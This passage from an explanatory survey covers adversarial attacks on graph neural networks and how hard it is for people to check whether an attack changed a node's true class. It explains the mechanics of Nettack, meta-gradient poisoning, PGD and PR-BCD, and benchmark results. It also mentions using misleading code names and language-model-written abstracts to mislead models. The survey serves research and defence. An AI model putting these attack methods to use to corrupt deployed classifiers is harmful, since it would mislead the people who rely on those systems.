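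In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much people depend on these cues. They gave 50 computer science undergraduates short functions in Python or JavaScript and asked what each would output for a given input.

| Version of the function | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% |
| Uninformative names | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% |
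| Altered control flow | 34.2% |
| Altered control flow and uninformative names | 31.1% |

Each version received only about 120 answers, so the two-point loss from uninformative names amounts to two or three answers and could easily be chance. The change in speed was larger. Students averaged 140 seconds with the original code and about a minute longer with the altered versions. The experiment probably also understates the value of names, because even the "original" functions had the neutral name `myFunct`.

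Predicting what a program outputs is also different from recognising what it is for. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked language models to summarise code with and without its original names. GPT-4o identified a Minesweeper game from the original code, but after the renaming it only described updates to a grid, line by line. Across a collection of such programs, the score for its summaries of whole classes (bundles of related functions) fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. For solutions to programming contests, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Le and colleagues explain the smaller drop by noting that contest code already has short, generic names and that its structure shows its purpose. For example, a function that turns a string into a palindrome was still recognisable after its variables were renamed.

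These results are about models, and GPT-4o was also the judge, so they can only suggest what a person would recognise. They still fit the theory, since ordinary application code loses much of its recognisable content when it loses its names, while a well-known algorithm keeps that content.

Most code that people write has recognisable parts, but an attacker can rewrite them at will. An attacker can give a variable that holds a password any name, whereas an attack on a photograph cannot turn a wheel into a gown within the usual limit on how much the image may change. Shen and colleagues found that misleading names bias language models towards the meaning the names suggest. People may be biased the same way, so evidence that quotes an attacker's identifiers can be readable and still mislead. Readers can compare the names with what the code does, a defense that photographs do not offer. Casalnuovo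 and colleagues cite a tool that detected malicious Android apps by looking for mismatches between the text on the screen and the program's actions.

### A molecule and a citation network

Sun and colleagues list drug molecules, social networks, road traffic and online shop customers among the data that researchers represent as graphs. What a person can recognise in them varies greatly.

Leaving out hydrogen, aspirin can be represented as a graph with 13 nodes for its atoms and 13 edges for its bonds. A chemist sees a ring of six carbon atoms with two functional groups attached, an ester and a carboxyl group. Functional groups are small arrangements of atoms that recur in many molecules and behave in known ways; the carboxyl group makes aspirin an acid. If an attack deleted an edge in that group, a chemist could name what it had broken. The chemist would also notice if an added edge gave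 a carbon atom a fifth bond, since carbon normally forms four.

Suppose an attack on a citation network adds an edge between node 1,204 and node 77. Each node has a row of ones and zeros recording which words appear in its paper, but if the dataset comes without its word list, nobody can tell which word the 310th entry stands for. An analyst can still report that node 1,204 had one link and now has two, and that its new neighbour shares none of its words, so a person can read some evidence even about parts they don't recognise. But the analyst cannot say what the papers are about, or whether one would plausibly cite the other.

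Suppose someone restores the titles and abstracts. Node 1,204 turns out to be a paper on training neural networks, and node 77 a paper on enzymes. A reader can now see that the citation is odd, and can check that the first paper is still about machine learning. The graph, the model and the edit have not changed. The reader had lacked documentation, which the publisher of a dataset can include or leave out.

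Restoring the text can lead to explanations that are readable but unfaithful to the model. The model received only the ones and zeros, so a reader might attribute its error to a phrase in the abstract that was never in its input.

Text does not always determine the true label either. Gosch and colleagues observe that graphs are difficult to inspect manually, so it is unclear whether the usual attacks preserve the correct class. This matters most when the class depends on the links themselves, as with a person's community in a social network.

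### How large a network people can read

An aspirin molecule can be drawn legibly on a page, but a whole citation network cannot. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested the legibility of node-link diagrams, the usual drawings of circles joined by lines. They asked 22 people with a background in computer science to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes in 42 networks of 25 to 175 nodes, and allowed them to answer "unsure".

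| Edges per node | Size from which most answers were wrong or "unsure" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 nodes |
| 4 | 75 nodes |
| 6 | 50 nodes |

Participants did about as well as guessing on graphs with six edges per node and at least 75 nodes. Pupil size and most measures of brain activity rose with difficulty and then fell, probably because people had given up.

The participants could not zoom, filter or highlight, as an analyst normally could. An analyst also rarely needs the whole network, because a two-layer GNN's prediction depends only on nodes within two edges of the target. In a network with two edges per node, the average degree is four, since every edge touches two nodes. A typical target then has 4 neighbours, each with 3 further neighbours, which makes 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 nodes to draw. With six edges per node, the average degree is 12 and the total is 1 + 12 + 132 = 145 nodes, probably too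 many to read without help. These are rough figures, and one heavily cited paper among the neighbours could add hundreds of nodes.

Finding a path is also harder than some of the other tasks an analyst faces. *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams* (2014) tested drawings that also mark groups of nodes. Quadrupling the density lowered accuracy on questions about connections from 85% to 80% but had no significant effect on questions about single nodes or groups.

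Spotting an added edge by eye is unreliable. Guckes, Beyer and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Human Detected Differences in Directed Acyclic Graphs* that people who compare two drawings of a graph miss some of the changes, especially where the drawing is dense. If nodes move between the drawings, people may also see changes that did not happen. However, a computer that has both the clean and the attacked graph can list and mark the edges that differ. A person then has to understand what a marked edge means, which depends on what the nodes stand for.

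Little is known about larger drawings. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of experiments with node-link diagrams, found that researchers rarely tested the limits of size directly. *The Perception of Stress in Graph Drawings* (2024) still used sparse graphs of 10 to 50 nodes, and noted that good layouts become harder to produce as graphs grow.

### Which sense is missing in which case

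| Input | How a person could confirm the label | Exact behaviour | Recognisable parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | By looking, if they know the classes | No | Objects and their parts |
| Complete program | By analysing or running it | Yes, apart from undefined behaviour | Names, comments, familiar constructions |
| Program stripped of names and comments | By analysing or running it | Yes, apart from undefined behaviour | Familiar constructions |
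| Molecule | Often only by laboratory tests | No | Functional groups |
| Citation network, numbers only | Not from the data | No | None, only patterns of links |
| Citation network with text | By reading the paper | No | Papers and their subjects |

If the expert's remark means that graphs and code lack recognisable parts, it fits the citation network without text and, to a lesser degree, programs without names. It does not fit molecules, documented networks or ordinary source code. For these, the more serious problem is that the true label is hard to check after an attack. People can easily see that an attacked image of a cat still shows a cat, but they can't tell at a glance whether an altered molecule is still harmless or a long program still contains its security flaw. An analyst could therefore name every part that an attack changed and still not know whether the model was wrong to change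 its answer.

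## How attacks on graph data work

Cora, a citation network that researchers often use to test graph attacks, has 2,708 papers and therefore about 3.7 million pairs. An attacker can add or remove an edge between any pair, and a single well-chosen edit can sometimes change a prediction. Attack algorithms differ mainly in how they find that edit without testing every pair.

### What an attacker can edit

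*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists three kinds of edit: adding or deleting edges, changing a node's features, and injecting new nodes. The edits an attacker can make depend on what the attacker controls. For example, a spammer can create fake followers but cannot easily delete a link between two strangers.

In a citation network, an attacker usually changes a paper's features by switching a word's entry from 0 to 1, as if the paper contained that word. Some models instead use a language model to compute the features from each node's text. The attacker then has to find wording that produces the intended feature values, so injecting readable text is a separate type of attack.

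A targeted attack aims at particular nodes, while an untargeted one tries to lower the model's accuracy across all nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) also distinguishes direct attacks, which edit the target itself, from influencer attacks, which edit only other nodes. In an influencer attack, for example, a fraudster might manipulate a few hijacked accounts to change the prediction for an account the fraudster doesn't control.

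### How one added edge flips a prediction

A GNN might average a node's score with its neighbours' scores, then assign the node to class A if the mean is positive and class B if it is negative. In this example, the target node has a score of 0.2, and its two neighbours have scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Edit | Calculation | Mean | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 | 0.4 | A |
| Remove the neighbour at 0.6 | (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 | 0.3 | A |
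| Lower the target's own score to −0.5 | (−0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 | 0.17 | A |
| Add a neighbour at −2.0 | (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 2.0) / 4 | −0.2 | B |

Removing edges can't flip this target, because even without any neighbours it has a score of 0.2. Adding an edge is more powerful because the attacker can connect the target to the node with the most harmful score in the graph. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found the same difference in real attacks, and it considers only added edges for that reason.

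A node with 20 neighbours and the same mean of 0.4 is much harder to flip. Its 21 scores add up to 8.4, so one new neighbour at −2.0 lowers the mean only to 6.4 / 22, or 0.29. The attacker would need five such neighbours to make the mean negative.

A graph convolutional network (GCN) uses a weighted sum instead of a plain average. Fang and colleagues estimate the harm done by a new edge between target u and node v as

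harm(u, v) = D(u, v) / √((n_u + 1)(n_v + 1))

where D measures how dissimilar the two nodes are, and n counts a node's neighbours and the node itself before the edit. For a target with two neighbours, the weight on D is 0.35 if the new neighbour had no other links and 0.07 if it already had 49. For a target with 20 neighbours, even a new neighbour without other links gets a weight of only 0.15. The most harmful neighbour is therefore both very different from the target and poorly connected.

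An influencer attack needs a GNN with at least two layers. Suppose the averaging model averages twice, and the target's two neighbours have no other links. The target's final score is then 0.37. Linking a new node at −2.0 to the neighbour at 0.6 lowers the target's score to 0.10, and linking another such node to the other neighbour lowers it to −0.16. The attacker needs two edges to flip the target this way, whereas one edge to the target itself would be enough.

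### Nettack scores every possible edit

Zügner and colleagues built Nettack, the attack that later studies most often use for comparison. It attacks a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function between the layers. Without that function, the layers' two weight matrices merge into a single matrix W, and the class scores for all nodes are

Â² X W

where X holds the node features and Â is the matrix built from the edges. For a target t that the model originally assigns to class y, the attack runs as follows:

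1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph.
2. List the edits that the rules allow. These rules include statistical tests meant to keep the changes unnoticeable.
3. For each edit, calculate how far the strongest wrong class would then lead the original class: max over c ≠ y of [Â²XW]_tc − [Â²XW]_ty.
4. Make the edit that gives the largest lead.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget is used up.

The linear surrogate makes step 3 fast. An edge edit leaves XW unchanged, and the target's scores depend on only the target's row of Â². Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time. Switching on word i at node u changes the lead of class c by [Â²]_tu · (W_ic − W_iy), which takes one subtraction and one multiplication.

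These scores are exact for the surrogate, while gradients may not be. The researchers found that gradients often differed from the actual effects of flipping edges, sometimes even on whether an edit would help the attacker. For the real target model, the scores are only estimates. The search is greedy, taking the best single edit each time, so it can miss two edits that work only in combination.

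In the first results, from 2018, an attack on a version of Cora reduced a GCN's accuracy on the targets from 90% to 1%, even though the researchers retrained the GCN on the attacked graph. Influencer attacks reduced it to 67%. However, the budget was the target's degree plus two, so a target with three links could receive five edits. With budgets this large, even an attack that added random links to papers of other classes reduced accuracy to 61%.

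### Meta-gradients attack the training process

Nettack trains its surrogate once, on the clean graph. In a poisoning attack, however, the victim trains on the altered graph, so each edit also changes the weights the victim's model learns. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, account for this by treating the graph as a parameter of the training process. They calculate a meta-gradient, which measures how the loss after training would respond to a small change in each edge.

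Write A for the table of edges, θ_t for the weights after t training steps and α for the step size. One training step is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α · ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A)

Because every step uses A, the final weights θ_T depend on it too. The full effect of an edge on the attacker's loss L is then

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

The term ∂L/∂A measures the edge's effect on a model with fixed weights. The rest of the gradient measures the edge's effect through the learned weights, and the attacker computes it by backpropagating through every training step.

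The attacker wants to raise the loss on the unlabelled papers but doesn't know their labels, so it uses the surrogate's predictions instead. It then gives each pair of nodes the score g · (1 − 2a), where g is the pair's meta-gradient and a is 1 if the edge exists and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − 2a) reverses the sign for existing edges because they can only be removed. The attacker flips the allowed pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from new random weights and repeats the process.

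A 2019 attack changed 5% of the edges in a version of the Cora citation network, about 400 edits, and raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, another citation network, changing the same share of edges made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored the edges. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) found that attacks of this type spread their edits unevenly between labelled and unlabelled nodes.

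In another experiment, Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of a graph's edges, trained one model on the clean graph and one on the altered graph, and then tested each model on the other graph. The model trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. The model trained on the altered graph was only 52% accurate even on the clean graph, so almost all the damage was in the learned weights. An analyst who held the model fixed and swapped edges between the two graphs, as a vulnerability map does with patches, would miss most of the attack.

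### Fractional edges and large graphs

To apply projected gradient descent (PGD) to edges, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, give every pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1, which represents how far the attack has flipped that pair. At 0.3, an absent edge counts as 0.3 of an edge and a present one as 0.7. The loss now changes smoothly, so the attacker can repeat the step

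s ← Π [ s + η · ∇L(s) ]

where η is the step size. The projection Π returns every value to the range from 0 to 1 and keeps their sum within the budget. To do this, it subtracts the same amount from all the values and cuts off whatever falls outside the range.

Suppose the budget is two edits, and a step has produced the values 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for four possible edits. Subtracting 0.25 from each and limiting the results to between 0 and 1 gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 2. The attacker then treats these values as probabilities and draws 20 random sets of whole edits. The first edit is in every set, the second in about 65% of them and the third in about 35%. Sets with three edits exceed the budget, so the attacker discards them and keeps the most damaging of the rest.

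In the 2019 experiments, this attack raised a GCN's error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0% by changing 5% of the edges. If the victim can retrain the model, a variant alternates between improving the attack and improving the model's weights against it.

The method needs one number for every pair of nodes. That is manageable for Cora, but a citation network of 169,000 papers has about 14 billion pairs. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on one random block of pairs at a time. After each update, it keeps the promising pairs and replaces the others with new random ones. According to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023), the extra memory grows only with the block size, and researchers have applied the attack to graphs of up to 100 million nodes.

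PR-BCD never examines most pairs of nodes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes an attack on the network of 169,000 papers. The attack used blocks of one million pairs and replaced pairs over 200 rounds, so it examined at most about 1.4% of all pairs. It can still work because many different edges do similar damage, but another run may return different edges. An analyst's explanation of why one set of edges fooled the model therefore covers only one of many possible attacks.

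### Injecting new nodes

An attacker who creates a node chooses its features as well as its links. In the averaging example, adding a neighbour at −2.0 did not change the prediction for the node with 20 neighbours. If the attacker could create a neighbour with a score of −10, the sum would fall from 8.4 to −1.6 and a single edge would flip the prediction. Limits on the features of new nodes therefore matter as much as limits on their number. Restricting features to ones and zeros is one such limit, because no word can then count for more than 1.

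Jin and colleagues give NIPA as an example of node injection. It is an untargeted poisoning attack in which the attacker has the training data but not the model's weights. Injection is often more realistic than editing existing nodes, since anyone can open an account on a social network. It also complicates the comparison that vulnerability analysis relies on. An analyst can delete an injected node to see whether the prediction recovers, but can't replace it with a clean version because the clean graph doesn't contain one.

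### How strong current attacks are

Published success rates are hard to compare because researchers used different budgets, targets and models. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (May 2026), Ngo, Alom and colleagues retested six well-known attacks and a naive baseline under common rules. They used 453,461 training runs, about 78% of them to tune the models. The benchmark covers only node classification, so its results don't apply to models that classify whole molecules.

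The researchers split each network's nodes at random five times, except for the network of 169,000 papers, which came with a single fixed split. They tuned the model on each split and repeated the attacks three times. Each run had 50 targets that the model classified correctly before the attack. The attackers knew the training data but not the model's weights, so they worked on surrogate models. The table gives the share of targets misclassified on Cora after one edit at test time. GNNGuard is a defended model that gives little or no weight to edges between dissimilar nodes.

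| Attack | How it chooses the edit | Plain GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | Fractional edges, in random blocks | 32.1% | 8.1% |
| Nettack | Exact scores on a linear surrogate | 29.6% | 6.8% |
| PGD | Fractional edges, all pairs at once | 29.3% | 6.8% |
| GOttack | Candidates filtered by their structural role | 28.5% | 8.4% |
| FGA | Largest gradient | 27.9% | 6.7% |
| SGA | Gradients in a small subgraph around the target | 26.3% | 8.4% |
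| Naive baseline | Random, with a preference for influential nodes | 13.2% | 6.3% |

On the plain GCN, the optimised attacks fooled the model on roughly 2 to 2.4 times as many targets as the baseline. The ranking of the optimised attacks means little because their results typically varied by about four percentage points between repetitions. With five edits instead of one, Nettack's success rate rose to 64% and the baseline's to 32%.

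The baseline uses no surrogate and no gradients. It decides at random whether to add or remove an edge. When adding, it links the target to the best-connected node in a random sample. This is a poor choice against a GCN, because the formula gives such neighbours little weight. Against defended models, however, the baseline surprisingly achieved the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 test-time settings on citation networks. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defense designers prepare for sophisticated attacks and may overlook simple ones.

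GNNGuard's low rates probably overstate its strength because the attackers did not try to evade its similarity check, for example by choosing neighbours just similar enough to keep their weight. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* found that evaluations of defenses are too optimistic when attackers do not adapt. Ngo and colleagues tried a version of PR-BCD that attacks defended models directly and report only marginal differences, but they excluded attacks built around a defense's core mechanism.

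GNNGuard also relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class or similar features. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages where linked pages often belong to different classes, GNNGuard removed every edge. All attacks then had a success rate of zero because the model no longer used the graph.

### How targets and tuning distorted earlier results

Most earlier studies chose their targets as the 2018 Nettack paper did: the 10 nodes that the model classified most confidently, the 10 it classified least confidently, and 20 at random. This selection includes few nodes with many links, whose classifications are the hardest to change. Ngo and colleagues averaged the success rates of the three strongest attacks over four undefended models on Cora. The average was 88% for nodes with one link, 61% for those with five and 31% for those with ten. The decline was uneven, with rates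 of 47% at twelve links and 6% at fourteen.

The benchmark therefore reserves 10 of its 50 targets for the nodes with the highest degree and 10 for those with the lowest. Selecting targets by degree lowered the measured success of attacks by 9.8 points on average, and by about 26 points for the PR-BCD attack in one setting on PubMed, a larger citation network.

This corrects one bias but doesn't give the rate for a typical paper. Papers in Cora have fewer than four links on average, so a random sample would include few highly connected papers and would probably be easier to attack than the benchmark's targets. For a network where most nodes have dozens of links, the benchmark may overstate the danger.

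Tuning has a less predictable effect on attack success. Many earlier studies attacked models with fixed settings, whereas anyone deploying a model would first choose the settings that work best on validation data. In the benchmark, tuning changed success rates by about 5 points on average, with the largest drop being 16 points and the largest rise 19. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes harder on PubMed. A success rate from an earlier study may therefore be too high or too low, and a reader cannot tell which without rerunning the experiment.

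The type of network can matter more than either choice. On Squirrel, another network of Wikipedia pages with low homophily, one edit by PR-BCD fooled a plain GCN on 70% of targets, while one by Nettack fooled it on 2%. On the citation network of 169,000 papers, Ngo and colleagues could finish testing only two of the attacks and the baseline within their 120-hour limit. SGA was the strongest there, succeeding on 37% of targets after one edit and 59% after five.

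## When a changed graph still means the same

The success rates of graph attacks count every changed prediction as a model error. This is right only if the target's true class has stayed the same. Nobody can confirm that by looking at a network of thousands of nodes, so researchers have to use substitutes for human inspection. Sun and colleagues list several possible measures of the distance between a clean and an attacked graph, such as the number of neighbours that nodes share, but add that few researchers have studied them in depth for attacks.

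Most substitutes test whether a defender would notice the change, not whether it alters the right answer. A single forged link may go unnoticed even though it makes another class more likely to be correct, and an obvious edit may leave the correct class unchanged.

### A cap on the number of edits

The simplest substitute is a limit on the number of edits, but how much change this allows depends on the target's degree. Three edits hardly matter to a paper with 200 links, but they can remove every link from a paper with three, and most papers in Cora are closer to the latter.

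A cap for the whole network can be looser still. Gosch and colleagues point out that a 5% budget allows 263 edits in the version of Cora with 5,278 edges, and the attacker may concentrate them anywhere. Fang and colleagues cap the edits to each target at its degree and describe the resulting changes as unnoticeable, though a paper can end up with as many forged links as real ones.

### Nettack's tests for degrees and words

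Zügner and colleagues thought that a budget might not be enough, so they gave Nettack two further tests that every edit has to pass.

One test concerns the degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one link, how many have two, and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree x is proportional to x^(−α). The test fits one curve to the clean and attacked graphs together, then a separate curve to each, and compares how well they fit:

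Λ = 2 · [ ℓ(clean) + ℓ(attacked) − ℓ(both together) ]

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when a curve fits the degrees better. If the two graphs have the same distribution, fitting separate curves improves the fit only slightly, so Λ is close to 0. Nettack allows an edit only if Λ stays below 0.004. Two independent samples from the same power law would fail this test 95% of the time, but an attacked graph passes more easily because five edits change the degrees of at most ten nodes and leave all the others identical.

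The other test concerns the words in a paper. Nettack may add word i to a paper with the set of words S only if

(1/|S|) · Σ_{j∈S} E_ij / d_j > σ

where E_ij is 1 if words i and j already occur together in some paper, and d_j is the number of different words that occur with j. The threshold σ is half the highest value that any word could reach. Suppose a paper contains just "neuron", which occurs with 10 other words, and "method", which occurs with 100. The highest possible value is (1/10 + 1/100) / 2 = 0.055, so the threshold is 0.0275. A new word that has occurred only with "neuron" scores 0.05 and passes. One that has occurred only with "method" scores 0.005 and fails, because "method" occurs with almost anything.

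Without these tests, Nettack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models, which a reader would find odd. With the tests, the attack still succeeded, and the words it most often added to neural network papers included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference".

These words are harder to notice, but they are also typical of another class in the same dataset, probabilistic models. A paper on neural networks that gains all three might reasonably belong in that class. The test makes the edits more plausible but may also make them more likely to change the correct label.

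### Rewiring a graph without changing any degree

The degree test has a more basic weakness, which Gosch and colleagues show with a counterexample. If an attacker replaces the edges i–j and u–v with i–v and u–j, each of the four nodes loses one link and gains one, so every degree stays the same and Λ is exactly 0.

Now suppose i and j are machine learning papers, and u and v are biology papers. The swap has turned two links within a subject into two links between subjects. By repeating it, an attacker can turn a network where papers cite their own subject into one where they mostly cite the other, without changing any node's degree.

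A cap on edits would keep swaps from rewiring the whole network, but it would still allow local damage. Each swap takes four edits, two removals and two additions. The 263 edits in the Cora example would be enough for 65 swaps, which could replace every link of about 20 papers with three links each.

Degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree, fails in the same way because the attacker need only choose edges whose endpoints have matching degrees. Both measures ignore node classes, so neither can show whether the evidence about a class has changed.

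### Homophily limits for injected nodes

A test that compares features comes closer to the classes. Chen and colleagues proposed one in 2022 for attacks that inject new nodes, and Gosch and colleagues describe it in detail. It defines the homophily of a node u as

h_u = cos( Σ_j X_j / √(d_j d_u), X_u )

The sum runs over the neighbours of u, X_j holds the features of neighbour j, and d is the degree. The cosine is 1 if the neighbours' combined features point in the same direction as those of u, and 0 if the neighbours share no words with u.

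Chen and colleagues found that injected nodes produced homophily values that the clean graph did not have. A defender could look for these values, and an attacker can avoid them by limiting how much the attack changes homophily. Attacks that only add or remove edges between existing nodes hardly changed the distribution of homophily values, so this limit barely restricts them.

The limit also does not guarantee that the class is unchanged. In a large network, some papers from another class will happen to use much the same words as the target. Linking the target to them barely changes its homophily, even though all its new neighbours belong to the wrong class.

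### A reference classifier in place of a viewer

Gosch and colleagues replace the viewer with a second classifier g, the reference, which indicates the true class of a node before and after the attack. The model under attack is f. If both give the same correct answer for the clean graph, an edit has one of four outcomes:

| | f keeps its answer | f changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **g keeps its answer** | Robust | Adversarial example |
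| **g changes its answer** | Over-robust | Justified change |

In symbols, a changed graph G′ is an adversarial example for node v if

f(G)_v = g(G)_v, g(G′)_v = g(G)_v and f(G′)_v ≠ g(G′)_v

An over-robust model makes the opposite mistake by keeping its old prediction when the correct answer has changed, like an image model that still predicts "3" after the digit has become a "5". This raises its score on the usual robustness measurements. For example, a model that assigns every node to the same class is useless, but it gets a perfect score because no edit can change its prediction.

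Judging whether a changed graph still means the same requires a good reference for the right answer. For some mathematical problems on graphs, a computer can work out exactly how an edit changes that answer, but it can't do this for networks of papers or people. Gosch and colleagues therefore used artificial networks, where they had written the rules that generate the links.

### The block model by hand

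The main test bed is a contextual stochastic block model. Each of 1,000 nodes belongs to one of two classes with equal probability. Two nodes of the same class have a 0.63% chance of being linked and two nodes of different classes a 0.15% chance, which gives about the same number of links per node as in Cora. Each node also has 21 features, drawn from a bell curve around the average of its class. K is the number of standard deviations between the two averages. At K = 1, the best possible classifier is right 68% of the time using features alone and 92% of the time using both features and links.

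That best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, is the reference. Given the probabilities above and the classes of all the other nodes, it assigns the target to the more probable class. It can do this by adding up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of one class's probability divided by the other's.

A link to a node of class A is 0.63 / 0.15 = 4.2 times more likely if the target is also in class A, and the natural logarithm of 4.2 is 1.435. Adding the link also removes the slight evidence that came from its absence, ln(0.9985 / 0.9937) = 0.005. Each new link therefore shifts the log-odds by 1.44. Missing links to the rest of the network roughly cancel out, because the two classes are about equal in size. If the target has r links to its own class and w to the other, the log-odds in favour of its class are about

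1.44 · (r − w) + evidence from features

A node with three right-class links and no others thus loses all its structural evidence once the attacker adds three wrong-class links. If the node already has one wrong-class link, adding two more is enough. The table shows this second case, with r = 3 and w = 1. At K = 1 the features contribute 0.5 on average.

| Added wrong-class links | Log-odds for the original class | Probability of the original class |
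|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.88 + 0.5 = 3.38 | 97% |
| 1 | 1.44 + 0.5 = 1.94 | 87% |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | −1.44 + 0.5 = −0.94 | 28% |

After the third edit, a model is correct to change its prediction. This node is fairly typical, since nodes in these networks average 3.2 links to nodes of their own class and 0.7 to nodes of other classes.

Gosch and colleagues linked each test node to as many nodes from other classes as the budget allowed, then counted how often the reference classifier's prediction changed.

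| Budget per node | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edit | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 edits | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 edits | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as the node's degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus two | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row uses the budget from the original Nettack experiments, which allows adding the node's original number of links plus two. At K = 1, this changes the class of nearly every node because wrong-class links then outnumber right-class ones by at least two. By the formula, the features would need to contribute more than 2.88 in log-odds to keep the original class, which happens for fewer than 1% of nodes.

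These percentages are the share of nodes whose class can change within the budget. They are not the share of successful attacks that are invalid, because an attack may fool the model before using up its budget. As K rises, the features alone identify the class more reliably and links matter less. At K = 5, the Bayes classifier is right 99% of the time without any links.

### Robustness past the change of class

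Over-robustness is the share of a model's measured robustness that lies beyond the point where the reference changes its answer. In the worked example, a budget equal to the node's degree allows four edits. If a GNN keeps its prediction through all four, its robustness by the usual measure is 4. Only the first two edits leave the true class unchanged, so half of that robustness is over-robustness.

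With this budget and K = 0.5, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness of a GCN. The attack linked each target to the wrong-class nodes with the most similar features. A GCN receives features and links but not the known classes of the neighbours, so it has little basis for distinguishing these nodes from nodes of the target's own class. For a network that ignored links, and whose predictions therefore never changed, the share was 35.6%.

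Label propagation supplies the missing information by spreading known classes along the links. When Gosch and colleagues applied it to the GCN's output, over-robustness fell to 20.9% and accuracy on clean graphs rose from 72% to 86%. They also prove that, for a newly added node, a classifier can in principle be as robust and as accurate as possible at the same time, if robustness is measured only against edits that preserve the class.

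Stronger attacks revealed much less over-robustness. For the same GCN it was 11.4% under Nettack and 7.6% under an attack that used the GCN's own gradients. This may be because dissimilar neighbours with few other links do a GCN the most harm, according to link noise, a harm formula that Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, whereas every wrong-class link moves the reference by the same 1.44. An attacker who chooses the noisiest links can therefore fool the GCN before the true class changes, while one who chooses similar-looking neighbours is likely to change the true class first.

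Link noise does not itself measure whether an edit preserves the class. Fang and colleagues' two strongest attacks linked targets almost entirely to nodes of other classes, with at most 1% of the added neighbors sharing the target's class, so nearly all the added links were of the kind that moves the reference. The better of the two attacks fooled a GCN on 97% of targets in Cora, with a budget equal to each target's degree. Some of these changes in prediction may have been justified, but the noise scores cannot be used to identify which.

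Gosch and colleagues also ran Nettack with and without its degree test on artificial networks whose degrees follow a power law. They measured almost the same over-robustness both ways, as one would expect from the counterexample with swapped edges.

### How far the artificial networks are a guide

In the block model, a node receives its class before it receives any links, so a forged link does not change that class, but it can change which class the evidence supports. In a citation network, for example, a paper on neural networks is still about neural networks after someone adds three false citations to biology. The block model shows that the data may no longer justify the old answer, not that the answer has become false. These two claims are closer when links help define the class, as they do for community membership.

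The networks are also simpler than real ones, with two classes, known probabilities and few nodes of very high degree. A second type of artificial network that included such nodes gave similar results.

No comparable reference exists for Cora, so the evidence there is indirect. On a variant of the network, Gosch and colleagues linked papers to similar-looking ones from a single wrong class. More than half of the papers that started with one link kept their predicted class after gaining ten more. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the most resistant cases, though the words in those papers may have justified some of the predictions.

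Earlier comparisons between models are still useful if the attack was strong. Under Nettack and the gradient attack, models ranked in nearly the same order whether or not the measure accounted for changes in the true class. When the attack added links to randomly chosen wrong-class nodes, the order could reverse. Label propagation looked least robust by the usual measure, but after correcting for changes in the true class, it was the most robust at K = 0.5 and below.

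An analyst can use the same arithmetic as a rough warning. If an attack on a homophilous network leaves the target with more wrong-class links than right-class ones, the changed prediction may be a reasonable response to the new data. The analyst should then look for other evidence of the true class, such as the text of the paper, before calling the change an error.

### Injected nodes with readable text

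Text can also make injected nodes easier to judge. Most injection attacks create only a row of numbers, but someone who wants to add a forged paper to a citation network has to write an abstract. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, tried three ways of writing one. The table gives one of the strongest results on Cora for each method.

| How the attacker writes the text | GCN accuracy, clean | GCN accuracy, attacked | Resulting text |
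|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise the numbers, then convert them into text | 87% | 66% | Incoherent |
| Ask a language model for misleading abstracts | 87% | 81% | Readable |
| Choose harmful words, then ask a language model to use them | 86% | 48% | Readable if the list is short |

Injecting optimised numbers directly, without text, reduced accuracy to 31%. Converting the numbers to text made the attack much weaker because they did not correspond to any normal text.

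The third method avoids this problem by using features that record only whether each of 500 words is present. The attacker can then specify the features exactly, but every additional harmful word makes the abstract harder to write. Lei and colleagues derive how many harmful words fit into an injected text that must also resemble its target. If the target uses k words from the list, the new text may use m, and the cosine similarity between them must reach c, the maximum is about

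m − c · √(m · k)

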